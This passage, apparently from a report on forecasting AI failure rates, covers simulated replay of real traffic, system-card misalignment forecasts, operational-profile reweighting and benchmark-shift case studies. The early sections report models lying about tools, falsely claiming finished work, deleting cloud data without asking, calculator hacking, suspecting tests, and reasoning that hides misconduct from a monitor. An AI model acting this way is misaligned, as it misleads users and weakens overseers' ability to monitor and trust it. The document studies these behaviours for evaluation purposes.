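Replay is much harder with agents. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and accounts that have changed since the original run. Restoring them all to their earlier state is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the live systems is worse, because the model could cause the harm the test is meant to detect, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

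Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. They tried it on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees for which they could recover the complete code. To check realism, they used the paired comparison described earlier, with GPT-5.4 judging which run was real. With a basic tool simulator, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

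The team then gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the record of the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past commands and responses from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

With all four, the judge's error rate rose to the 49.5% mentioned earlier, about what it would get by guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks in this environment, its misbehaviour rates were also close to those in real internal use.

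The original record helps least when the new model does something the old one didn't. If GPT-5.5 tries a command that GPT-5.4 never used, the simulator has to make up more of the response, and these are the runs that interest a developer most. How well simulated runs pass for real ones also depends on the judge. OpenAI later used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge for other models and tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated run as the real one 42% to 43% of the time, so it was right slightly more often than not.

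### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's logs. In 63.9% of cases, the team correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would misbehave more often, which is better than chance but not accurate enough to settle a close decision.

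Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and graders use it to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the honesty-related behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) compared WildChat rates with production rates for 19 behaviours, using five OpenAI models. The correlation was 0.65. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was less than about 11-fold, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

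Unsurprisingly, WildChat did worst on the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors on these about 37 times as large as on the rest. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold across the eight honesty-related behaviours, which include all six of these. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so they presumably use different kinds of average. Either way, an auditor shouldn't use WildChat to forecast how an agent will behave.

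Public conversations allow comparisons between models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge every reply. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Since Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios and WildChat consists largely of brief, ordinary conversations, the researchers wonder whether both rankings just reflect general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

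### What a replay can miss

The simulation stops after one reply, but in real use the user's next message depends on that reply. A model that is slightly too agreeable in each reply may affect the user over a whole conversation in ways that no single reply shows. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. But emotional reliance, which one would expect to build up over a conversation, was three times as common in production as in the forecast, and the study doesn't establish why.

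Old traffic also contains few requests for features that the old version lacked, such as the ability to issue refunds in the earlier example. Sampling more old conversations doesn't solve this problem. The researchers warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Replaying conversations can miss rare failures. A simulation of 1 million replies has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. OpenAI puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends using the method alongside adversarial testing. Selecting riskier prefixes more often, then weighting the results to correct for that, would let the method detect rarer failures, but the team has not yet done this. Common failures are much easier to detect. The support assistant fails in 1.82%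 of its replies at the shop, so 5,000 replayed replies would contain about 90 failures.

The search for unknown misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of some 700,000 real conversations found nothing new, and the team concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit catching everything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that is one retrospective success, in which the audit would have found calculator hacking before release when run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common in that model.

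Graders make mistakes, and the check after release can't reveal them because the same graders produce both the forecast and the result. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 20 good replies in every 100,000. If the true rate of a behaviour doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 25 to 30. A developer who forecast no change would appear to be off by a factor of 1.2, when the real error was a factor of 2.

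### Use in OpenAI's system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a deployment simulation that used GPT-5.5's conversations to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release. The company compared simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. It predicted that the new model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as the old one, with sexual content up by 40% (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and bad responses about mental health down by roughly 40%. It also predicted fewer false claims to have finished work.

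OpenAI tested each change at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests. Twenty such tests would produce up to two false alarms on average. OpenAI reported four significant changes, so one or two of them may be due to chance. The environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for the other behaviours.

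OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the same card should have contained the next test of the method. The company says it had changed the simulation too much since then to check the forecasts fairly. The one partial check was for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and monitoring of the model's real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

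OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to be explained by chance. But Astra may not have misbehaved half as often, because the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct than its predecessor's. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such signs barely changed the result, but this removes only the suspicions that a model wrote down. The card's safety and alignment sections don't include a forecast for ChatGPT traffic or check the one made for GPT-5.6 Sol.

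GPT-5.4 therefore appears to be the only release for which anyone has published frozen forecasts of this kind alongside the production rates. No outside group seems to have repeated the study, and none could do so in full without a developer's private logs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, OpenAI now argues that decisions about the pace of AI development should rest on evidence that people outside the companies can examine. Outsiders can read the GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry, but they must rely on OpenAI's report of the production counts used to test them.

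## Recalculating a failure rate for a different pattern of use

An assessor who has measured a failure rate for each demand class can estimate the overall rate for a new customer without running new tests. The assessor keeps the class rates qᵢ and replaces the old shares pᵢ with the new customer's shares pᵢ′:

Q′ = Σ pᵢ′qᵢ

This is how the same support assistant had a failure rate of 1.82% at the shop and 7.1% at the equipment maker. The calculation assumes that the assistant fails as often on each class of input for the new customer as it did in the tests. It also needs results for each class, so customers can't do it if the supplier publishes only an overall rate.

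A recalculated rate can be much less precise than the original. If the assessor ran 1,000 tests in the shop's proportions, only 90 covered technical faults and 10 covered injuries, yet these two classes account for almost all of the equipment maker's failures. The recalculated 7.1% would have a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for 1,000 tests in the equipment maker's proportions. About 140 tests in those proportions would give the same precision as the shop's 1,000.

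### Which errors in the profile matter

The same arithmetic shows how much harm a wrong profile does. The change in the overall rate is Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)qᵢ. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the changes in the shares add up to zero, and subtracting the same number from every qᵢ leaves the sum unchanged. If that number is the old overall rate Q, the result is

Q′ − Q = Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)(qᵢ − Q)

Each class contributes the change in its share multiplied by the difference between its failure rate and the old average. This is the calculation for the move from the shop to the equipment maker:

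| Demand class | Change in share | Class rate minus 1.82% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | −40 points | −1.32 points | +0.53 points |
| Refund requests | −20 points | +0.18 points | −0.04 points |
| Technical faults | +51 points | +6.18 points | +3.15 points |
| Injury questions | +9 points | +18.18 points | +1.64 points |
| Total | 0 | | +5.28 points |

Refund requests lose 20 points of share with almost no effect, because they fail about as often as the average demand. Injury questions gain only 9 points but add 1.64 points to the failure rate. An assessor at the shop should therefore check the share of injury questions first. If it were 2% instead of 1%, the overall rate would rise by 0.18 points. Underestimating refund requests by ten points would change it by only 0.03. (Both figures assume that the other classes shrink in proportion.)

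An error in the shares matters only if some classes fail more often than others. GPT-4o's scores on the two reading tests mentioned earlier are far apart. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also gave those tests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, which scored 90.0% and 84.0%. If the first test's share of the mix drops from nine-tenths to one-tenth, GPT-4o's overall score falls from 87.3% to 58.8%, while Sonnet's falls only from 89.4% to 84.6%. GPT-4o's score on the second test is in some doubt. The paper's table lists it as 55.2%, by far the lowest of four models, but the paper's discussion of a chart ranks GPT-4o second on the same test.

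Earlier studies of conventional software disagree about how much errors in the operational profile affect the reliability estimate. Musa (1994) found that in 99.4% of the configurations he studied, the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the occurrence probabilities. Pasquini and colleagues (1996) also found little effect, though its size depended on how thoroughly engineers had tested the software. Chen and colleagues, using four models of how reliability improves as developers remove faults, found that the error in the estimate grew linearly with the error in the profile. *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty* (Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo, 2020) summarises these studies and attributes the disagreement to differences in their models and case studies.

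The formula suggests how both sides could be right. If each class's failure rate stays fixed, doubling every error in the shares doubles the error in the overall rate, which is the straight line that Chen and colleagues found. The line's slope depends on how much failure rates differ between classes, and the line can be almost flat. Thorough testing would tend to flatten it, because developers fix the faults that cause the most failures. Confirming this inference would require the class failure rates from each study.

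A failure rate estimated from the wrong profile can have a large relative error even when the line relating the rate to a class's share of use is nearly flat. For example, a program might fail on one in 100 demands of a rare class and one in 100,000 of all others. If the rare class grows from 0.1% to 1% of use, the overall rate rises from about 2 to 11 failures per 100,000 demands. The program then fails more than five times as often, although the absolute rise in the failure rate is only a hundredth of the change in the share and could make the profile look unimportant.

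### What a distance between profiles can tell an assessor

An assessor who knows how far two profiles differ can bound the difference between their overall failure rates without knowing the failure rate of each class. If each class has the same failure rate in both settings, the overall rates differ by at most D, the measure used earlier to compare class shares.

D is 40% for the shop and the test set with equal shares, but their failure rates differ by only 5.8 percentage points. The limit is loose because it allows for a system that always fails on the classes with a larger share in the tests and never fails on the others. An assessor who knows only that every class's failure rate lies between 0.5% and 20% can lower the limit to 0.40 × 19.5, or 7.8 points.

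D alone is almost useless for supporting claims of low failure rates. To claim a failure rate below one in 10,000, a supplier would need D to be less than 0.0001, even if the system never failed on the test profile. A single untested class that makes up one demand in 10,000 would make D too large, and a log of 10,000 demands has a 37% chance of containing no example of that class.

### When no test has failed

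Tests of a very reliable system may produce no failures. Every measured class rate is then zero, so the recalculated rate for any profile is also zero, which is too optimistic. The assessor needs to recalculate the confidence bound instead.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a formula for this. If class i had nᵢ tests, the probability that none of the tests failed is the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. For a confidence of 1 − α, the assessor considers every combination of class rates that makes this probability at least α, and looks for the one with the highest overall rate Σ pᵢqᵢ. Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never greater than e^(−nq), all these combinations satisfy

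Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget. It is about 3.0 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. Raising the failure rate of class i uses up the budget in proportion to nᵢ and raises the overall rate in proportion to pᵢ. The overall rate is therefore highest when the whole budget goes to the class with the most use per test, which gives the bound

Q ≤ (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If N tests are divided among the classes in the same proportions as real use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, and the bound is ln(1/α)/N, almost the same as the ordinary bound. Otherwise, the bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the tests.

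The example that Bishop and Povyakalo work through has 3,000 tests in five classes:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests and original use | Share of changed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With the original profile, the 95% bound is 0.001. When class 3 grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, its share of use becomes 51 times its share of the tests, and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040. In effect, only about 59 of the 3,000 tests are usable, because only six are of class 3 and those six must make up 10.2% of the set.

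The simple formula is never lower than the exact bound, but it can be far too high for a class with very few tests. With fewer than three tests at 95% confidence, or fewer than five at 99%, a class can fail every time without using up the budget. The assessor should then count that class's whole share of real use as failures and give the rest of the budget to the class with the next-largest ratio. A class with no tests uses none of the budget, so if it makes up 2% of real use, the bound must be above 2%, however many tests the other classes have passed.

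A rival formula by Ehrenberger is less pessimistic but unsafe. It in effect replaces the largest ratio with an average of the ratios, weighted by use, so the well-tested classes offset the poorly tested one, even though all the undiscovered failures could be in that one class. For the changed profile, his formula gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

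### Choosing tests that allow for other profiles

An assessor who expects the profile to change can add tests in advance. If the share of a class might rise by Δp, another NΔp tests of that class will keep the increase from raising the bound. In the example, 300 extra tests of class 3 cover a rise of ten percentage points. But the same rise in class 1, now the worst case, could still increase the bound by a factor of 2.3, to about 0.0023. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the bound at 0.001 whichever class grows by ten points.

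Small allowances for rare classes require far fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving each of 50 very rare classes at least five tests would add no more than 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to support a target failure rate of one in a thousand at 99% confidence. But five tests out of 4,600 cover a class only up to about 0.1% of use. If the assessor knows only that no class will exceed some share p_max, every class needs (p_max / target) × ln(1/α) tests, where α is one minus the confidence level. With the same target and confidence, a p_max of 20% requires about 920 tests per class.

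A chat assistant will seldom complete thousands of tests without any failure, but it might complete them without one serious kind of failure, such as revealing another customer's order. The next table shows the 95% bounds from the simple formula if the support assistant completed 3,000 tests without such a leak, for two ways of dividing those tests among the four classes.

| Division of the tests | Shop | Equipment maker | Any profile |
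|---|---|---|---|
| In the shop's proportions | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 750 in each class | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | 0.0040 |

Dividing the tests in the shop's proportions gives the shop its lowest bound, but the equipment maker's bound is ten times higher. The equipment maker's largest ratio is for injury questions, which had only 30 tests, although technical faults are six times as common in the equipment maker's use. Dividing the tests equally among the classes more than doubles the shop's bound, but no other mix of these classes can raise the bound above 0.004. A supplier with one customer would probably test in that customer's proportions, while a supplier that doesn't know its next customers has good reason to divide the tests equally.

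Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, had earlier asked whether testers could choose a "fair" test profile that would give the same bound whatever the later use. He worked from the program's code instead of its inputs. Suppose developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. The faults that survive many tests will then be ones that seldom cause failures. After T tests, the probability that a given fault survives and then causes a failure on the next test is less than 1/(eT), so the bound for N faults is N/(eT). The developers have to estimate N.

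To adjust this bound for a new profile, Bishop divides how often each segment of code runs in use by how often it runs in the tests, then averages these ratios, giving longer segments more weight. In a program with two equally long branches, tests that divide evenly between them are fair. If later use sends 99% of demands down one branch, the rise in one ratio cancels the fall in the other, so the bound stays the same. But if 99% of the tests take one branch and later use divides evenly, the bound is 17 times higher.

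He tried this on a program that decides when to shut down a reactor, using three distributions of input values for 10,000 test cycles each:

| Input values in the tests | Largest increase in the bound under the other two distributions | Calculated limit for any profile |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the range | 1.2 times | 6.6 times |
| Mostly near the extremes | 6.2 times | 10 times |
| Mostly near the centre | 346 times | 1,059 times |

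Tests that used central values did badly because much of the program handled values near the limits. Those tests never ran six of the program's 140 reachable code segments. Bishop also measured how often each of 12 known faults caused a failure under each distribution, and the calculated failure rates stayed within the rescaled bounds. The method also worked for a second program, which had 28 known faults.

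Loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another make a perfectly fair profile unlikely in real software. The theory also assumes that each fault sits in one segment and that every line is equally likely to contain a fault. Bishop therefore advises against replacing realistic tests with fair ones, and suggests adding tests of rarely used code. Counting code segments would help little with a language model, which runs much the same code to write a poem as to explain a refund. The nearest equivalent is to run the same number of tests in each demand class, but this protects only against changes in the shares of those classes.

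### When the new profile is uncertain

The new customer's shares are usually estimates, and the failure rate should reflect their uncertainty. Pietrantuono and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution to describe the plausible sets of shares and a separate beta distribution for each class to describe its plausible failure rates. To update these distributions, the assessor only has to add the new counts of demands and failures to the old ones. The expected overall failure rate is still a weighted sum, with each class's expected failure rate multiplied by its expected share.

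The standard formulas for the Dirichlet distribution also show how much uncertainty comes from the shares alone. If the class rates are known and the shares come from a log of A demands, the variance of the overall rate is

(Σ pᵢqᵢ² − Q²) / (A + 1)

The numerator measures how much the failure rate varies between classes. For the shop, a log of 500 demands gives a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, much smaller than the standard error of 0.41 points from 1,000 tests allocated in proportion to use. A log of 50 demands gives 0.39 points, so the profile would contribute about as much uncertainty as the tests.

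In the researchers' invented example, a service fails on five of 4,000 requests, which fall into five classes. The expected failure rate is 0.26% if the least reliable class makes up 10% of use, and 0.52% if that class grows to 40%, with the increase taken from the most reliable class. With the shares observed in the 4,000 requests, the expected rate is 0.25%. Another 100 requests with four failures raise it to 0.34%. Almost all of that increase comes from the failures, because the 100 new requests barely change the estimated shares.

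The team then tested the method on five web services that process text. They ran 500 tests on each, divided equally among the classes, then simulated real use by changing the shares at random and sending 2,500 requests. They measured the "true" failure rate on a further 10,000 requests. The average error in the estimated failure rate fell from 2.43 percentage points after the tests to 0.51 after the simulated use. In a second experiment, the profile changed again partway through, and the researchers chose how much past data to use by checking which amount best predicted the latest shares. The average error was then 0.49 points after a moderate change and 1.85 after a large one, compared with 2.85 and 5.4 when they used all the past data.

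These results show that data from use can correct an estimate based on the wrong profile, but they don't show that the method is better than counting failures in use. The proportion of failures among the first 2,500 requests would have had an average error of about 0.6 points, nearly the same as the method's 0.51. The researchers compared their method with a more elaborate technique, the Kalman filter, but not with this count, and they ran each experiment only once per service. The method has a clearer advantage when the assessor knows the new shares but has few graded results from the new use.

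Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adapted this approach to language models in a method called HIP-LLM. It uses results for one kind of coding task to inform the estimate for another, but treats coding and reading as independent. The assessor gives a range of starting assumptions instead of a single set, and the method returns a range of possible failure rates. It also calculates the chance of completing several tasks in a row without a failure, which makes the effect of the mix of tasks easier to see. With an 87.3% success rate per task, GPT-4o would have about a 26% chance of getting ten independent tasks right, but at 58.8%, the chance would be 0.5%.

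The researchers' simulations only partly support the expectation that a more accurate profile gives a more accurate estimate. The simulations generated test results for a system whose true success rate was 58.6%. With a few hundred simulated tests in most classes, HIP-LLM's error was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points when the shares came from the sizes of the data sets, and 0.4 to 1.2 points with the true shares. With ten times as many tests, a simpler model in the same comparison had a larger error with the true shares (0.68 points) than with the data-set shares (0.47 points). HIP-LLM's large-sample figures can't show which shares give the better estimate, because two of the published ranges for the median lie outside the 90% intervals that should contain them. A wrong profile can give a better estimate by chance when its error cancels an error in the class rates, so a fair comparison would need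 many simulated sets of results.

Tunctürk and colleagues apply HIP-LLM to each of the three models in their chemistry system, then calculate how often the majority vote fails. Because the failure rate is a weighted sum, it is highest and lowest at the ends of the range they allow for the share of substances with a single hazard statement. The assessor needs to calculate only those two cases. With more than two classes, the extremes occur at the corners of the set of permitted profiles.

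Their results also show that the profile can affect which design an assessor chooses. With 20% single-statement substances, the upper limit of the failure range is 3.6% for the best model alone and 6.2% for the vote. With 80%, the same results for each class give 6.6% for the best model and 4.1% for the vote. An assessor who compared only upper limits would therefore switch from the best model to the vote. But no model failed on a single-statement substance in any run, so the vote's apparent advantage in that class comes from the method's starting assumptions and from failures on other substances. An assessor should test more single-statement substances before changing the design.

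A buyer can also calculate how wrong the profile would have to be to change the decision. Of the two support assistants compared earlier, the first fails less often at the shop and the second fails less often at the equipment maker. The two would fail equally often if the shop's profile moved about an eighth of the way towards the equipment maker's, to roughly 15% technical faults and 2% injury questions. If the shop can't rule out that mix from its log, it doesn't yet know which assistant to buy.

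## Why a measured failure rate can still be wrong in a new setting

Recalculating a failure rate changes the class shares but keeps the failure rate that the tests gave for each class. Write qᵢ for the tested rate in class i, qᵢ′ for the rate in the new setting and pᵢ′ for the new share. The true overall rate then differs from the recalculated one by

Σ pᵢ′(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)

Suppose the equipment maker's customers ask about older machines, and the assistant fails on 12% of their technical questions instead of 8%. The true overall failure rate is then 9.5%, not the recalculated 7.1%, and a more accurate profile wouldn't reveal the difference.

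A class rate can change because the inputs differ or because someone judges the outputs differently, and comparisons of a benchmark with real use often mix the two. To separate them, an assessor can have the test's own grader mark a sample of outputs from the new setting. If T is the failure rate in the tests, F the rate in use as users judge it, and R the rate in use under the test's rules, then

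F − T = (R − T) + (F − R)

The difference between the failure rate in testing and the rate users report is the effect of the inputs plus the effect of the grading. Suppose a system fails 2% of its tests, users report failures in 10% of real outputs, and the test's grader finds failures in 5% of those same outputs. Then three of the eight percentage points come from the inputs (5 − 2) and five come from the grading (10 − 5).

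### Harder inputs in the same class

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They searched the same photo site for images from a similar period, had online workers check the labels, and picked ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. The classes had equal shares in both sets, so recalculating the failure rate from the class shares would predict no change. But accuracy was typically 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the model that had done best on the original set failed on 27.8% of the new images, up from 17.1%.

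Chance can't explain the drop, because a sample of 10,000 images gives a margin of error of only about one point. There is also good evidence against overfitting. Developers had spent years tuning models on the original test images, so if overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This doesn't rule out a loss from overfitting that was the same for every model.

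The most likely cause is that the new images were harder. For each image, Recht and colleagues recorded the fraction of workers who agreed that it belonged to its class, and used these fractions to draw three test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original set, accuracy was 2 points higher on the images that workers chose most often, 3 points lower on images that at least 70% of workers chose, and 12 points lower on images matched to the original set's level of agreement. The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, so the change was almost entirely in the inputs.

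An assessor may not be able to tell which inputs are harder. SWE-bench gives a coding agent a real issue from an open-source project and runs tests on the agent's fix. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applied the same method to newer issues. The best agent it tested solved 22.96% of the issues from projects that SWE-bench used, but 18.89% of those from other projects. The other projects generally had less code, so an assessor who judged difficulty by size would have expected the opposite. The models may have learned more about the SWE-bench projects in training, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Current agents score much higher.

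Hospital data give an idea of how far a recalculated rate can be from the real one. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many US hospitals, sells a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers set the alert threshold at each system so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. If a missed case and a false alarm both count as failures, the published figures give these results for two of the systems:

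| | University of Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 35 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Missed cases among them | 40% | 40% |
| False alarms among other patients | 17% | 4% |
| Overall failure rate | 17.9% | 4.6% |

An assessor who combined Michigan's class rates with MetroHealth's shares would predict a failure rate of 17.4% at MetroHealth, almost four times the actual rate. Patients without sepsis stayed longer at Michigan (a median of 0.7 days, compared with 0.2 at MetroHealth), and the median patient there received 93 scores, compared with 11 at MetroHealth. More scores mean more chances of a false alarm, which probably explains part of the difference. Michigan and MetroHealth had also each tuned the model on their own records, so they were not running exactly the same program.

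### Inputs that the tests never covered

Camelyon17 is a set of breast-tissue images from several hospitals, used to test whether models can identify which images contain a tumour. It belongs to WILDS, a public collection of data sets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on images from some of the hospitals and tested them on images from another. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals used in training scored from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one.

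The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue, while the definition of a tumour stayed the same. Dividing the tests into "tumour" and "no tumour" therefore could not have revealed this change in the inputs. Training on altered copies of the images narrowed the range of scores at the new hospital but did not eliminate it.

Sometimes a new class of input appears in a place the assessor already knows. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* explains that the increase could have come from the model becoming less accurate on the new mix of patients. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have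 been justified. Even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. An assessor can't tell from a count of alerts whether the failure rate rose or more patients were very sick.

### A different correct answer or outcome

The same output can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a shop's customers that they have 30 days to return an item. If a second shop with a 14-day return policy buys the assistant, the same answer is a failure there. The second shop must grade the answers again under its own policy, because reweighting the first shop's results would keep grades based on the 30-day policy.

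In medicine, a model's predictions are often graded against a definition of the disease. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a 2021 validation, also led by Wong, in which the first version of Epic's model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong internal results. Wong and colleagues list three possible reasons for the gap between Epic's results and those of outside researchers: the model may have generalised poorly, it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and some comparisons used labels that were not based on clinical criteria. Different patients may therefore explain only some of the gap, although the model is often cited as one that failed in a new setting.

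Measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, graded version 2 in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before any sepsis began, and 0.62 when they graded every score separately. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second.

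Excluding cases from a test can have a similar effect. The validation of version 2 left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%.

Coding benchmarks have the same weakness when incorrect work passes their tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the project's tests on fixes that had passed, and compared the results with those of the programmers' own fix. On average, 7.8% of the accepted fixes were wrong, and counting them as failures lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

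*SWE-ABS* (2026) added deliberately demanding tests and found larger drops. One agent's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, and other leading agents fell by about 11 to 17 points. Two agents that used the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, with different supporting software were 3.2 points apart under the old tests and 8.6 under the new ones. The stricter figure is closer to an agent's real failure rate only if the added tests reject wrong fixes and accept all the right ones.

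### Requests that leave information out

Benchmark writers usually put everything a model needs into the question, but users often don't. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents. Of these, 88% described only the problem, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link, compared with 7% of SWE-bench's issues. The researchers then cut 381 benchmark issues down to match the real requests and rewrote them in casual language, keeping the code and tests the same.

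All seven models solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 points on average. The average failure rate rose from 47.1% to 56.2% on bug fixes and from 59.5% to 63.1% on requests for new features. Reweighting the old failure rates for a different mix of these two classes could not have predicted the loss, because the rate rose within each class.

Kim and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. Leaving out the description of what the program should have done lowered scores on bug fixes by 8.0 points. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, or the details of the user's system, made no measurable difference on average, and neither did casual wording. An assessor could therefore divide bug reports into those that state the desired behaviour and those that don't, and count each kind.

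Although the tests stayed the same, the experiment may not have fully isolated the effect of changing the inputs. The tests check the behaviour described in the full issue, and a short request may not specify all of that behaviour. An agent could then write a fix that the user would accept but the tests reject. Real users can also answer follow-up questions, which the experiment didn't allow. The seven models tested did not include the strongest available.

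In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared models answering alone with people using the same models. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a common benchmark. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question 50 times. Paid participants then tried to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the models in their own words.

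The accuracy of the models working alone differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 points when the models could reply only with a letter, and 10 points when they could reply in ordinary text. About half of the 21-point difference therefore came from the test's answer format.

The conversations show where much of the remaining gap came from. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In 43% of them GPT-4o gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. These failures came from the inputs, since participants had often asked a related but different question or left out a crucial detail. In the other 36%, GPT-4o gave the right answer and the participant submitted something else. A benchmark would count those as successes because it grades the model's answer,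 whereas the study graded the participant's.

People also corrected some of the models' mistakes. With GPT-4o, participants did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%. A benchmark can therefore overstate how often a weak model fails in use and understate how often a strong one does. The researchers assigned the questions, and both models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to people using a current model on their own problems.

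Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones, but when GPT-4o played the user, the simulation greatly overestimated how well people would do because GPT-4o didn't make their mistakes. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy and that of real people using GPT-4o on new questions from 0.41 to 0.63. That is still too low for the simulator to replace people on individual questions.

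### Users and attackers who respond to the system

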